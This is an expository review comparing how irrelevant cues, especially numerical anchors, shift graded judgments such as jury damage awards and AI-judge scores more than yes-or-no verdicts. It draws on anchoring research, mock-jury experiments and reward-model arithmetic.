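# Drift in graded judgments and yes-or-no verdicts by human and AI evaluators

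## Graded answers, yes-or-no answers and what counts as drift

A graded judgment is an amount or a degree, such as a sum of money or a score from 0 to 5, while a yes-or-no verdict is a choice between two options, such as liable or not liable, or pass or fail. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied for decades how irrelevant information distorts the answers people give in court, and AI researchers now study a similar problem in language models that grade the output of other models. Both lines of work bear on the hypothesis that irrelevant information moves graded judgments more than it moves yes-or-no verdicts.

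A Los Angeles jury gave both yes-or-no and graded answers in 2026, in a trial over a crash that had killed two young brothers in Westlake Village, California, more than five years earlier. The jurors found two defendants negligent, according to ABC7's *Jury to weigh punitive damages in crash that killed 2 young brothers* (2026). They also found malice, which opened a further phase of the trial about punishment, according to FOX 11's *Grossman civil trial moves to punitive phase following record-setting $176M verdict* (2026). Those were yes-or-no decisions, but the jurors also had to choose an amount of compensation, which they set at $176 million. In the punishment phase, the family's lawyers urged them to add another $21 million, according to Law360's *Jury Urged To Add $21M To $176M Crash Verdict*.

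An AI judge, a language model used to evaluate text, can face a similar pair of tasks. Suppose a company uses one model to summarise medical articles and a second to check the summaries. An engineer can instruct the second model to label a summary "pass" or "fail", or to give the same summary an accuracy score from 0 to 5.

Jurors who decide liability and damages answer two different questions, one about fault and one about the size of a loss, and they answer them in different forms. If an irrelevant remark changes the award but not the liability verdict, the reason may be the form of the answer or the subject of the question. The engineer can keep the question fixed and change only the form, as can an experimenter with human subjects, but an ordinary trial doesn't do this.

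### From liability to a sum of money

Nearly every civil trial in the United States raises two issues, whether the defendant is liable and how much money the plaintiff should receive (Greene, *Psychological issues in the civil trial*, 2021). Jurors decide them in that order. The model verdict form for a simple negligence claim in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2024) is a special verdict, a list of separate questions that jurors answer one by one. They first answer yes or no on whether the defendant was negligent. If they answer no, they stop and the presiding juror signs the form. If they answer yes, they decide whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, and they stop there if the answer is no.

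Jurors fill in damages only after answering yes to two questions. The form has blank lines for dollar amounts, some for past and future economic losses, such as lost earnings and medical expenses, and others for noneconomic losses, meaning physical pain and mental suffering. It gives no minimum, maximum or worked example for these amounts. California has a longer form for cases where the defendant argues that the plaintiff was careless too, on which jurors also divide responsibility between the two sides in percentages that add up to 100. That form therefore combines yes-or-no answers, dollar amounts with no upper limit and percentages that cannot exceed 100.

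The damages discussed so far are compensatory, meaning that they should make up for what the plaintiff has lost. Punitive damages are meant to punish egregious conduct and deter others from repeating it. Greene and Bornstein (2000), in *Precious Little Guidance*, describe how jurors must turn from the plaintiff's condition to the defendant's behaviour and wealth. The standard of proof is often higher as well. A plaintiff proves compensatory damages by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. For punitive damages, California requires clear and convincing evidence, and a 1989 Colorado instruction that Greene and Bornstein reproduce required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. On California's form, *CACI No. VF-3900. Punitive Damages* (2025), jurors mark yes or no on whether the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and below that is another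 blank for a dollar amount.

Judges give jurors definitions and lists of factors, but very little help in choosing an amount of damages. Under *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress* (2025), a California judge tells jurors that "no fixed standard exists" for the amount of noneconomic damages and that they must rely on the evidence and their common sense. The instruction on punishment, *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025), likewise offers "no fixed formula". Jurors are to weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award bears a reasonable relationship to the harm, and what sum would punish and deter the defendant, given their finances. The notes for lawyers printed below the instruction quote the US Supreme Court's observation that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory sum are likely to satisfy the Constitution, but the text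 that the judge reads aloud contains no ratio.

Greene and Bornstein open with a North Carolina malpractice case in which jurors complained about how they had to set damages. A 28-year-old woman had suffered an infection and permanent brain injury after a caesarean section. The jury had evidence of several thousand dollars in medical bills and was told to be fair, just and reasonable and not to act from sympathy. After three and a half hours, it awarded $850,000. One juror said they had been "thrown in a box and had to come out with a number".

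The vagueness is partly deliberate. As Greene and Bornstein argue, the law of damages leaves its standards open so that juries can fit an award to the facts of a particular injury, which no schedule of prices could anticipate. But jurors without a clear list of what to consider may fall back on prejudice, or let their view of the defendant's fault affect a sum that should reflect only the plaintiff's loss.

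### How a score becomes a decision or a training signal

An AI judge works from a prompt that usually contains the original request, the answer under evaluation and instructions, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). The model generates text, and an ordinary program extracts the verdict or grade from it, such as the word "pass" or the digit 4. Developers use the results to compare models, filter data, or block poor answers before a user sees them.

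A reward model is a close relative whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. Developers commonly build one from pairs of answers in which a person, or another AI system, has marked the better of the two. Many use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

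Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, and the scores have no natural zero or fixed maximum.

The developer can then use the scores to train a further model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In one common arrangement, the model in training writes several answers to the same request. The algorithm then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 2.4, 2.5 and 3.1. The average is 2.5, so the algorithm lowers the probability of the answer that scored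 2.4. If a more confident tone, with no change of content, raised that answer's score by 0.3 to 2.7, the average would become about 2.58 and the algorithm would raise the answer's probability instead.

The developer could instead set an acceptance threshold of 3.0 and give a reward of 1 to answers that reach it and 0 to the rest. The answer scores 2.4 before it is rewritten in a confident tone and 2.7 after, so its reward is 0 both times. The underlying score has still risen by 0.3, but the reward doesn't show it. The same increase would take an answer that began at 2.8 past the threshold and change its reward from 0 to 1.

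### Drift, noise and anchors

Drift is a systematic change in an evaluator's answers when the thing judged has not changed in any relevant way. Relevance depends on the task. An extra 0.3 for a confident tone is drift if the developer wants the score to measure accuracy, but it may be a correct response to a better answer if the developer wants to reward persuasive writing.

Noise is unwanted scatter among answers to the same case. If ten juries watched a recording of one trial and awarded sums between $200,000 and $900,000, the variation among their awards would be noise. Ten more juries might watch the same recording with one irrelevant remark added and award between $400,000 and $1.1 million. If the difference between the two groups is too large for chance to explain, the remark has caused drift. A single award could not show this, because an award of $600,000, for example, falls within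 both ranges. The wider the scatter, the more juries a researcher needs to detect a shift of a given size.

One well-known cause of drift is an anchor, a number or label that an evaluator sees before judging and that pulls the answer towards it. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who received a 10 and 45% among those who received a 65. This 20-point difference was a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

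We can call this drift without knowing the true percentage. The two groups answered the same question and differed only in a number from a wheel, so the gap between their medians is enough to show drift. This helps in studying damages, where nobody can look up the correct award for a year of pain. But the gap does not show which group's answers shifted, or whether both did. A researcher needs a third group that sees no anchor to find that out.

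People can also generate an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among students who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few terms, which gives a smaller number in the ascending order, and then adjust too little from that result. Later psychologists have disputed whether insufficient adjustment explains anchoring in general.

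The wheel differs from a courtroom in two ways. Subjects had to compare the wheel's number with the quantity before estimating it, whereas jurors are not required to make such a comparison with a figure that a lawyer mentions. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, treats the importance of that comparison as unsettled. The wheel's number was also plainly uninformative, which is less clear of a damage request, the sum a plaintiff's lawyer asks the jury to award. Bystranowski and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a request may carry some information about how badly the plaintiff was hurt, in which case a juror who gives it some weight is not simply making a mistake. A higher award after a higher request counts as drift only to the extent that the request adds no information about the injury beyond what is in the evidence. An experimenter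 can come close to ensuring this by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the request, though jurors may still suspect that a lawyer who asks for more knows something they do not.

### Four forms of answer

"Graded" and "yes-or-no" are broad labels, and it helps to separate four forms of answer that discussions of bias often run together.

Dollar awards are the main example of an unbounded amount, which has no fixed maximum. *From Meaning to Money*, by Hans, Helm and Reyna, lists the unbounded scale as one reason awards vary. Two jurors who agree that an injury was severe may still write $500,000 and $5 million, because nothing on the form shows how many dollars a severe injury is worth. A few enormous awards can also pull the mean far above what most jurors wrote, so the choice between mean and median affects how large any drift appears.

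A bounded rating has a fixed top and bottom, as with a score from 0 to 5 or the percentage of fault on the California form. These endpoints give every evaluator some common reference. They also limit what a researcher can observe, since an answer that already has a 5 cannot rise however much its style appeals to the judge. Rounding hides small movements in the middle of the scale. If a judge must give whole numbers, an impression that drifts from 3.1 to 3.4 is recorded as a 3 both times. Bounded ratings can still drift, as the percentage estimates in the wheel-of-fortune experiment did.

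A yes-or-no verdict records whether a case meets a standard, such as negligence or an acceptance threshold. A single verdict can only change or stay the same, so drift becomes visible only over many verdicts, as a change in the share of yeses or as a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when someone adds an irrelevant cue. A flip rate has to be compared with how often verdicts change without the cue. If an AI judge reverses 5% of its verdicts when run twice on identical text and 7% when the cue is added, the cue accounts for only about two percentage points.

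A pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, involves no standard, so it differs from a yes-or-no verdict even though both have just two options and are easy to confuse. If both answers are bad, the judge still picks one, and it might fail any reasonable test of quality. Cues also work differently in a comparison. A confident tone may largely cancel out when both answers have it, but it can decide a close comparison when only one does. The order in which the answers appear can also cause drift, which can't happen when the judge sees one answer alone.

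Results for one of these forms need not hold for another. Saying that dollar awards drift more than verdicts requires a common unit, and there is no obvious way to convert between $200,000, half a point on a rating scale and a flip rate of 4%. Researchers can put the results on one scale by dividing each shift by the scatter of the answers, but a large shift in dollars can then look small if the awards vary widely. AI systems often use several of these forms in sequence. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model turns their choices into an unbounded score, and a threshold turns the score into a pass or fail. Drift can enter at any of these steps, and a researcher who looks only at the final result may not be able to tell where.

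## Theories of why a number moves when a verdict does not

An irrelevant remark can raise a dollar award without changing the liability verdict, and this could happen in two ways. The remark may have changed what jurors think of the case, but not by enough to change their verdict. Or it may not have changed their opinion at all, just the number they chose to express it. Only the first explanation predicts that the remark would change some verdicts in close cases.

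### How a cutoff hides drift

Imagine an evaluator whose impression of a case can be stronger or weaker, and who answers yes whenever the impression is strong enough. The strength of the impression is a latent score, meaning that nobody observes it directly, and the point above which the answer becomes yes is the cutoff. Call the score S and the cutoff t. Evaluators differ from one another and are not perfectly consistent themselves, so S varies even for a single case. Suppose that it follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation 1. (The standard deviation measures scatter, and setting it to 1 simply makes scatter the unit of measurement.) The share of yes verdicts is then

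P(yes) = P(S > t) = Φ(m − t)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Now add a cue that lowers S by 0.3 in every case. If evaluators report S as a graded judgment, the mean falls by 0.3 everywhere. The yes rate falls by an amount that depends on how far the case lies from the cutoff:

| Mean score before the cue | Yes rate before | Yes rate after | Fall in percentage points |
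|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above the cutoff | 97.7% | 95.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 above the cutoff | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 |
| At the cutoff | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 |
| 2 below the cutoff | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 |

Most evaluators' scores fall near the middle of the curve, so a small shift moves many evaluators across a cutoff there but very few across one far out in a tail. The same drift can therefore change many more verdicts in close cases than in clear ones. A developer who tests an AI judge mainly on summaries that are obviously good or obviously bad will find a low flip rate, even if every underlying score has moved.

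Verdicts also require larger samples than scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting this cue at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 175 evaluators per group who report scores. With yes-or-no verdicts, the experimenter needs about 275 per group when the case is evenly balanced, and more than 1,000 when the mean lies 2 above the cutoff. An experiment with 100 people per group could easily find an effect on scores and none on verdicts, even though the cue had moved the same impression in both cases.

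The yes rate depends only on the difference between the impression m and the cutoff t, so raising the cutoff by 0.3 has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the impression by 0.3. A juror who hears an enormous damage request might be just as convinced that the defendant was careless but want more proof before saying so. Verdicts alone cannot show whether the cutoff rose or the impression fell. The model also assumes that the graded answer and the verdict come from a single score. That is reasonable for an AI judge that grades a summary's accuracy or decides whether the same summary is accurate enough to pass, but less so for a juror, who may hold a firm view on liability and a vague one on damages.

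### A common unit for dollars, points and verdicts

The table also shows why a shift in points cannot be compared directly with a flip rate. The score drifted by 0.3 in every row, but the change in the yes rate ranged from 1.2 to 11.8 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the last row might conclude that verdicts barely drift, which is the opposite of what the third row suggests. Shifts in dollars are also hard to interpret without knowing the injury, because $200,000 is a large change for a broken finger and a small one for a wrongful death.

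Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some trials record whether patients recovered and others record how much they improved. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, list separate measures for the two kinds of result and note that reviewers may need to convert them into a consistent form. For graded answers, the usual choice is the standardised difference:

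d = (mean with the cue − mean without it) / standard deviation

A $200,000 shift in awards gives a d of 1 if the standard deviation is $200,000, but only 0.2 if it is $1 million. A few enormous awards can inflate the standard deviation, which is one reason to analyse the logarithms of awards instead.

For verdicts, the calculation starts from odds, the share of yeses divided by the share of noes. The odds ratio, or OR, is the odds with the cue divided by the odds without it. The conversion is

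d = ln(OR) × √3/π

which is the same as dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by about 1.81, as Chinn recommended in a 2000 paper on combining both types of result in a single review. The constant comes from the logistic distribution, a curve very similar to the normal one but with slightly heavier tails. If latent scores follow that curve, a given shift changes the log odds by the same amount wherever the cutoff happens to be. The standard logistic curve has a standard deviation of π/√3, so dividing by it turns the change in log odds into a number of standard deviations.

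In the example, the fall from 50% to 38.2% gives an odds ratio of 0.62 and a d of −0.27. The fall from 97.7% to 95.5% gives an odds ratio of 0.50 and a d of −0.38. The true shift was −0.30 both times, and the conversion is slightly off because the example used a normal curve. It is still much better than comparing 11.8 points with 2.2. But it assumes that the cutoff does not move and that the scatter is the same with and without the cue. Chinn also cautions that standardised effects are comparable only if the studies have similar variation. An experiment on students who all think alike will produce a larger d than one on a mixed group of adults, even if the cue moves both groups' awards by the same number of dollars.

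The common unit lets us estimate how far verdicts should move. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports that anchors shift numerical judgments by 0.825 on average (d, corrected for small samples). If a latent score moved by that much, a verdict that had split evaluators 50–50 would split them roughly 80–20, a change that would be easy to notice. So if anchors move numbers this much but have little effect on close verdicts, the cutoff cannot fully explain the difference, and the anchor must be changing something other than the impression behind the verdict.

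### What an anchor changes

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed for their wheel-of-fortune result. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes a later version by Epley and Gilovich, in which people start at the anchor and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible enough. Suppose a juror would accept anything from $300,000 to $900,000 as fair. The juror stops near $900,000 when starting from a request of $5 million, and near $300,000 when starting from an offer of $50,000, although the range of acceptable awards is the same in both cases. The paper adds that people also stop early because they are reluctant to give answers that seem extreme.

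On this account, the anchor should not affect a juror's verdict on liability, because a juror who answers yes or no has no number to adjust. It could still affect a verdict that depends on an estimate, such as when a doctor estimates each patient's chance of having a disease and treats those whose chance exceeds 30%. But people may not adjust in this way. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move from an anchor in a single direction, which the theory requires them to do.

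According to Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility model, the estimate moves because the evaluator's beliefs change. Bahník and Strack (2016) explain in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind information that fits the anchor, and this information is then more likely to shape the estimate. Someone who considers whether an injury could be worth $5 million thinks of the sleepless nights and the lost career. They may reject the figure, but those details are still fresh when they choose their own. Bahník and Strack infer that the anchor should have no effect if making the estimate would have brought the same information to mind anyway.

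If the selective accessibility model is right, verdicts in close cases should move along with the numbers when both concern the same subject, because the evidence looks different to the evaluator. Thinking about a plaintiff's pain should make a juror more likely to agree that the injury was severe. It gives the juror less reason to decide that the driver was careless, since carelessness depends on other facts. So the model is compatible with a stable liability verdict, but only because that verdict concerns a different subject from the award.

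Frederick and Mochon proposed a third mechanism in 2012, scale distortion, in which the belief doesn't change. After considering a small number, people find larger numbers on the same scale larger than they otherwise would, so they choose a lower number to express the same impression. For example, someone who has just considered 5 kilograms may think 500 kilograms sounds like a lot, and write 400 for an animal they would otherwise have put at 500. Scale distortion therefore makes the cleanest prediction for the hypothesis about graded and yes-or-no answers, which is that estimates should move while verdicts that rest on the impression should hold, even in close cases.

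Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, reviews several findings that support scale distortion theory. People's estimate of a giraffe's weight shifts towards their earlier estimate for a raccoon. An anchor usually has no effect on an estimate made in different units. Comparing an anchor with the price of a GPS device moves people's estimate of a camera's price about as much as comparing it with the price of the camera does. The camera result is hard to explain by selective accessibility, because facts about GPS devices should not help much in pricing a camera.

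Bahník then tested the theory. If an anchor works by distorting the scale at the moment of the estimate, later numbers on the same scale should distort it again and remove the first effect. In Prague, 512 participants saw 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and Angel Falls. For each object, a display like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object's height or length in metres was smaller or larger than that number. They estimated the measurements only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve questions about other objects always separated an object's anchor from its estimate.

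The original anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates were about 234 metres higher after an anchor of 1,000 than after an anchor of 1 (95% confidence interval 173 to 294). The anchor for the previous object made a difference of only about 18 metres, which could be due to chance, and the participant's previous estimate had a small effect that did not hold reliably across objects. Scale distortion predicts roughly the opposite, that the most recent number should have the most influence.

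The experiment does not rule out scale distortion. Participants may have settled on an estimate during the comparison, when the scale was distorted, and remembered it. They may have recalled the anchor later and distorted the scale again. They may even have treated each object as having its own scale, although Bahník finds this hard to reconcile with the inclusion of several famous tall structures among the 13 objects. Scale distortion also remains the best explanation of the giraffe and raccoon results. But the experiment does show that a strong anchoring effect can survive under conditions where distortion should have faded. Selective accessibility easily predicts this, and so does insufficient adjustment if people remember their anchors. The result therefore weakens the case for assuming that anchors change numbers but not beliefs.

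Bahník's result is in some tension with *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which found weaker or absent effects from random numbers and from numbers that people happen to see but don't compare with anything. Similarly, *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* found in five experiments that neither a number alone nor a suggestive phrase alone changed people's estimates, but the two together did. A stray figure in a case file probably biases a judgment less than a figure that somebody presents as a possible answer.

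The same paper discusses the compatibility principle, which holds that a cue counts for more when it matches the form of the answer. Offered a choice between 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, most people take the safer bet. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many put the higher price on the riskier one. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the size of the prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. By this reasoning, a damage request in dollars should affect awards more than it affects liability verdicts. But the principle does not imply that verdicts always move less than numbers. A cue in the form of a verdict, such as a note that an earlier reviewer had marked a summary "fail", might affect a pass/fail decision more than a score.

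### From an impression to a dollar amount

Theories of anchoring apply equally to estimates of a tower's height and to jury awards. Other theories specifically address how jurors turn an impression into a dollar amount.

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) starts from a distinction between two kinds of rating scale. The distinction comes from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation relates to the strength of its physical cause. The paper relies mainly on S. S. Stevens, who measured how people rate things like loudness and brightness. A category scale is bounded and has a verbal description at each end, while a magnitude scale starts at a meaningful zero and has no upper limit. Experimenters who use magnitude scales commonly supply a modulus, which is a reference case with an assigned value. For example, they might play a tone, tell everyone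 to call it 5, and ask them to rate other tones in proportion to it.

Without a modulus, people invent their own. In an example from Sunstein and colleagues, one observer gives a stimulus 200 and another gives it 10. If the first then gives a new stimulus 500, we can expect the second to give it 25. They agree that the new stimulus is two and a half times as strong and disagree only about the unit. We can write this as

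award = k × f(S)

where f(S) is the strength of the juror's impression on a scale that jurors share, and k is the juror's own unit. In the example, the first observer's k is 20 times the second's.

Punitive damages fit this description because jurors have a zero, no upper limit and no reference case. Like other judgments on such scales, their awards should vary widely, with a long tail of very high values and scatter that grows in proportion to the average. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) interpret their mock-jury results this way, after finding much closer agreement on ratings than on dollar amounts.

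Differences between jurors in the multiplier k are noise, not drift. But a juror with no unit must find one, and the lawyer's request is often the most prominent number available. If a high request leads every juror to raise k by half, every award rises by half. The impression S doesn't change, and neither does any verdict that depends on it. Sunstein and colleagues suspect that damage requests work this way, changing the dollar award directly rather than the wish to punish. The fixed ends of a rating scale partly serve as a modulus, so by the same reasoning a score from 0 to 6 should drift less than a dollar award. It could still drift if a cue changed S.

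The outrage model has three stages. A defendant's conduct provokes outrage in the juror. Outrage and other factors, such as the harm done, determine punitive intent, or how severely the juror wants to punish. The juror then translates punitive intent into dollars. Some influences affect only the last stage. A juror may want to punish a small firm and a giant company equally severely and still fine the giant far more, because a sum that would ruin the small firm would barely affect the giant. A change in the dollar figure is therefore weak evidence of a change in outrage.

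Reid Hastie generalised this account to other legal numbers in *The Challenge to Produce Useful "Legal Numbers"* (2011). In the resulting Intention + Anchor model, as Bystranowski and colleagues summarise it, the decision-maker weighs the evidence and arguments and forms a general intention to compensate or punish. They then pick out an anchor from the case, or occasionally generate one, and adjust it for aggravating facts, mitigating facts and the judge's instructions. The adjustment goes wrong because each change is too small and because facts that agree with the anchor come to mind more easily than facts that do not.

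In this model, the anchor should have little effect on a yes-or-no verdict, because the intention comes before the anchor. In court, however, a lawyer usually names a sum in closing argument, before the jurors have voted, so biased recall could begin while they are still deciding on liability. Underadjustment alone would change only the award, but biased recall could also change a close verdict if the facts recalled bear on fault as well as on the size of the loss.

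Hans and Reyna (2011), in *To Dollars from Sense*, propose a different account of how jurors turn evidence into an award. Their gist model draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information simultaneously as exact details and as gist, the general sense they make of it. In their model, jurors rely mostly on gist. They first make a categorical judgment about whether damages are warranted, then an ordinal one about whether the amount should be low, medium or high, and finally look for a number that fits. According to *From Meaning to Money*, that number may come from the medical bills, a lawyer's request, or everyday life, where a dollar is plainly low and a million dollars is plainly high.

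An anchor can have most of its effect when the juror is choosing a number, after deciding that damages are warranted and roughly how large they should be. The model therefore predicts stable verdicts and orderly rankings but unstable dollar amounts. It also predicts that many awards will be round numbers, which are easier to match to a vague idea of "high", and that awards jurors regard as medium will vary the most. But *From Meaning to Money* allows that a juror's view of how badly someone was hurt may affect their view of who was responsible, so a cue that made the injury seem worse could still change a close liability verdict.

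The gist model differs from scaling without a modulus in how it treats anchors. If a juror is sure that an award should be high but doesn't know how much money counts as high, a meaningful figure, such as a typical annual income, can help them express that judgment in dollars. Hans and Reyna would therefore expect a meaningful number to have more influence than an arbitrary one, and experimenters have tested meaningful numbers as a possible remedy. Under both theories, a lawyer can still sway jurors with a misleading figure, because jurors lack a firm sense of what the numbers mean.

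### Doctors who changed their estimates but not their treatments

Most anchoring experiments only ask people for a number. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) also asked their subjects what they would do. They gave 191 Iowa physicians a written case of a 32-year-old woman with ambiguous signs of a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal condition. Some doctors said whether her chance of having one was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. They all then estimated the chance and ticked the steps they would take, such as waiting, ordering a scan or giving anticoagulants.

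The average estimate was 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one. The researchers scored each doctor's plan from 1 (wait) to 3 (treat or hospitalise), and this score did not differ between the groups. In a similar experiment, HIV-positive patients estimated a partner's risk of infection after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43% and 64%, again with no significant difference in the care they recommended.

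Cutoffs may explain part of this, but not all of it. About two-thirds of the doctors chose testing as their most aggressive step, and a scan seems sensible whether the chance of an embolism is 23% or 53%. But doctors who gave higher estimates did tend to choose more aggressive treatment, with a correlation of 0.33. The anchor's correlation with the estimates was 0.51. If the anchor affected treatment only through the estimates, and estimates affected treatment as strongly as the 0.33 correlation suggests, the anchor's correlation with treatment should have been about 0.51 × 0.33 = 0.17. It was actually −0.01. Among the patients, the corresponding prediction was only 0.10, too small for an experiment with 81 usable answers to detect reliably.

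Brewer and colleagues also found that, among doctors with the same estimate, those who had seen the *low* anchor chose more aggressive treatment. They explain this by combining selective accessibility with scale distortion. The high anchor brings alarming information to mind, which pushes both the estimate and the aggressiveness of treatment up. But it also makes a 50% chance feel small beside 90%, which pushes the aggressiveness of treatment down. In their statistical model, the upward path has a strength of 0.51 × 0.46 = 0.23 and the downward path −0.24, so the two nearly cancel.

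The journal's editor suggested a simpler explanation. Some doctors may be worriers, who give high estimates and also prefer to treat, so estimates and treatments would rise together even if neither influenced the other. If two doctors both said 40%, one after the low anchor and one after the high anchor, the doctor with the low anchor reached 40% in spite of it, so that doctor is probably the greater worrier and treats more aggressively. The odd pattern would then appear even if anchors had no effect on treatment. Brewer and colleagues accept that this explanation is viable, but point out that other researchers have found that anchors influence what consumers later choose. The editor's explanation seems more likely because it doesn't require two opposing effects to be almost equal in size, and Bahník's later results give some reason to doubt that scale distortion is strong enough to offset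 the other effect.

Deliberate correction does not seem to explain why the anchor had no detectable effect on the doctors' treatment plans. Brewer and colleagues told some of them that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and asked them to justify their decisions in writing. This should have made them more careful, but the anchor moved their estimates just as much and still had no detectable effect on treatment.

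Treatment is also a different question from diagnosis. A stricter test would ask some doctors for a percentage and others whether the patient probably has an embolism. If the anchor had moved doctors' beliefs from around 23% to around 53%, many more should say yes after the high anchor, whereas the share saying yes should stay about the same if the anchor had changed only the percentages they gave.

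## Mock-jury experiments on ratings and dollar awards

Unlike the experiment on doctors, the 1998 experiment on punitive damages by Kahneman and colleagues used two forms of nearly the same question. For the same set of cases, some subjects rated on a bounded scale how severely a company should be punished, and others chose a dollar amount for it to pay, with no upper limit. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of graded judgment and does not include yes-or-no verdicts.

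### The same cases in points and in dollars

Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, read short written cases about a customer who had sued a firm over an injury. The subjects received $35 each. Each of the ten basic stories had one version with a medium-sized firm and another with a large firm, and four of them also came with either a milder or a more serious injury, for a total of 28 versions. The researchers told everyone to assume that the plaintiff had already won $200,000 in compensation.

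Each subject judged ten cases, one version of each story, and answered the same question about each. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and a second rated how much punishment the firm deserved, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

The researchers first compared the average answers of different social groups. Men's and women's punishment ratings correlated at 0.97 across the 28 cases, and the median correlation for all such comparisons was 0.99. Women were slightly harsher, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale, but ranked the cases in nearly the same order. These figures compare averages over large groups, and individuals within each group disagreed far more.

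The researchers built synthetic juries to see how much a small jury's verdict depends on who its members are. For each of the 28 cases, a computer drew twelve answers at random and took their median as the jury's verdict, which gave one complete set of verdicts. It repeated this with new juries until it had 60 sets each of outrage verdicts, punishment verdicts and dollar awards. The correlation between two sets shows how closely a second group of juries would have reproduced the first group's verdicts.

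The typical correlation between two sets of verdicts from twelve-member juries was 0.87 for outrage ratings, 0.89 for punishment ratings and 0.42 for dollar awards. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of verdicts that another set can predict, which is about 79% for punishment ratings and 18% for dollar awards. Enlarging the dollar juries to 30 members raised their correlation to 0.80, still below that of twelve-member juries giving ratings. The punishment juries' ratings also predicted the median award of all the subjects better than the dollar juries' awards did, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.69.

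The size of the defendant firm had no significant effect on either rating, but the average award was $526,398 against a medium-sized firm and $1,009,994 against a large one. This difference fits the outrage model's prediction, but it is not drift, because the law lets jurors consider a defendant's finances. A more serious injury raised both the punishment ratings and the awards.

The bounded ratings did drift in one respect. Every subject judged the first case by itself before opening a booklet with the other nine. People who saw a case by itself tended to rate it nearer the middle of the scale than people who saw it among others. Sunstein and colleagues consider this shift much less important than the scatter in dollar awards, but unlike that scatter, which is noise, the shift is systematic.

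### Where the scatter comes from

Jurors who differ only in their unit rank the cases identically, so converting each juror's awards to ranks removes disagreement about units and leaves only disagreement about which firms deserve more punishment.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman report in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* that the Texans' dollar awards put the cases in almost the same order as their punishment ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.91. People in both groups were evidently responding to much the same features of the cases, so most of the scatter in the awards probably arose when each person chose an amount. But the correlation is for awards combined across many people, and two individual juries would agree less closely. Each synthetic jury also judged only one case, so a jury with several people inclined to award millions could still move its case up the ranking.

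Taking logarithms of dollar awards alters them less drastically than ranking them. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so if one juror always awards ten times as much as another, the gap between them on a log scale stays the same. Schkade and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among individual answers came from differences between the cases. For Texans who judged a large firm in isolation, the share was 40% for punishment ratings, 3% for dollars and 46% for the logarithms of those dollars.

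We can use these percentages to estimate how well synthetic juries would have agreed in log dollars. If differences between cases account for a share ρ of the variation in individual answers, the expected correlation between averages of n people's answers is

R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 12, the formula gives 0.89 from the 40% for punishment ratings, the same as the agreement the researchers found between juries. It gives 0.91 from the 46% for log dollars. This is only an estimate, because the percentages come from part of the sample and the formula is for means, not medians. Still, it suggests that, in proportional terms, the dollar juries agreed about as well as the punishment juries.

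This complicates the explanation that jurors each invent their own unit. If one juror's unit is ten times another's, the difference remains after taking logarithms, so if units varied enormously, log awards should have been much noisier than ratings. Taking logarithms does remove the outsized influence of a few very high awards. In raw dollars, the gap between $10 million and $50 million is a hundred times the gap between $100,000 and $500,000, although both are fivefold differences.

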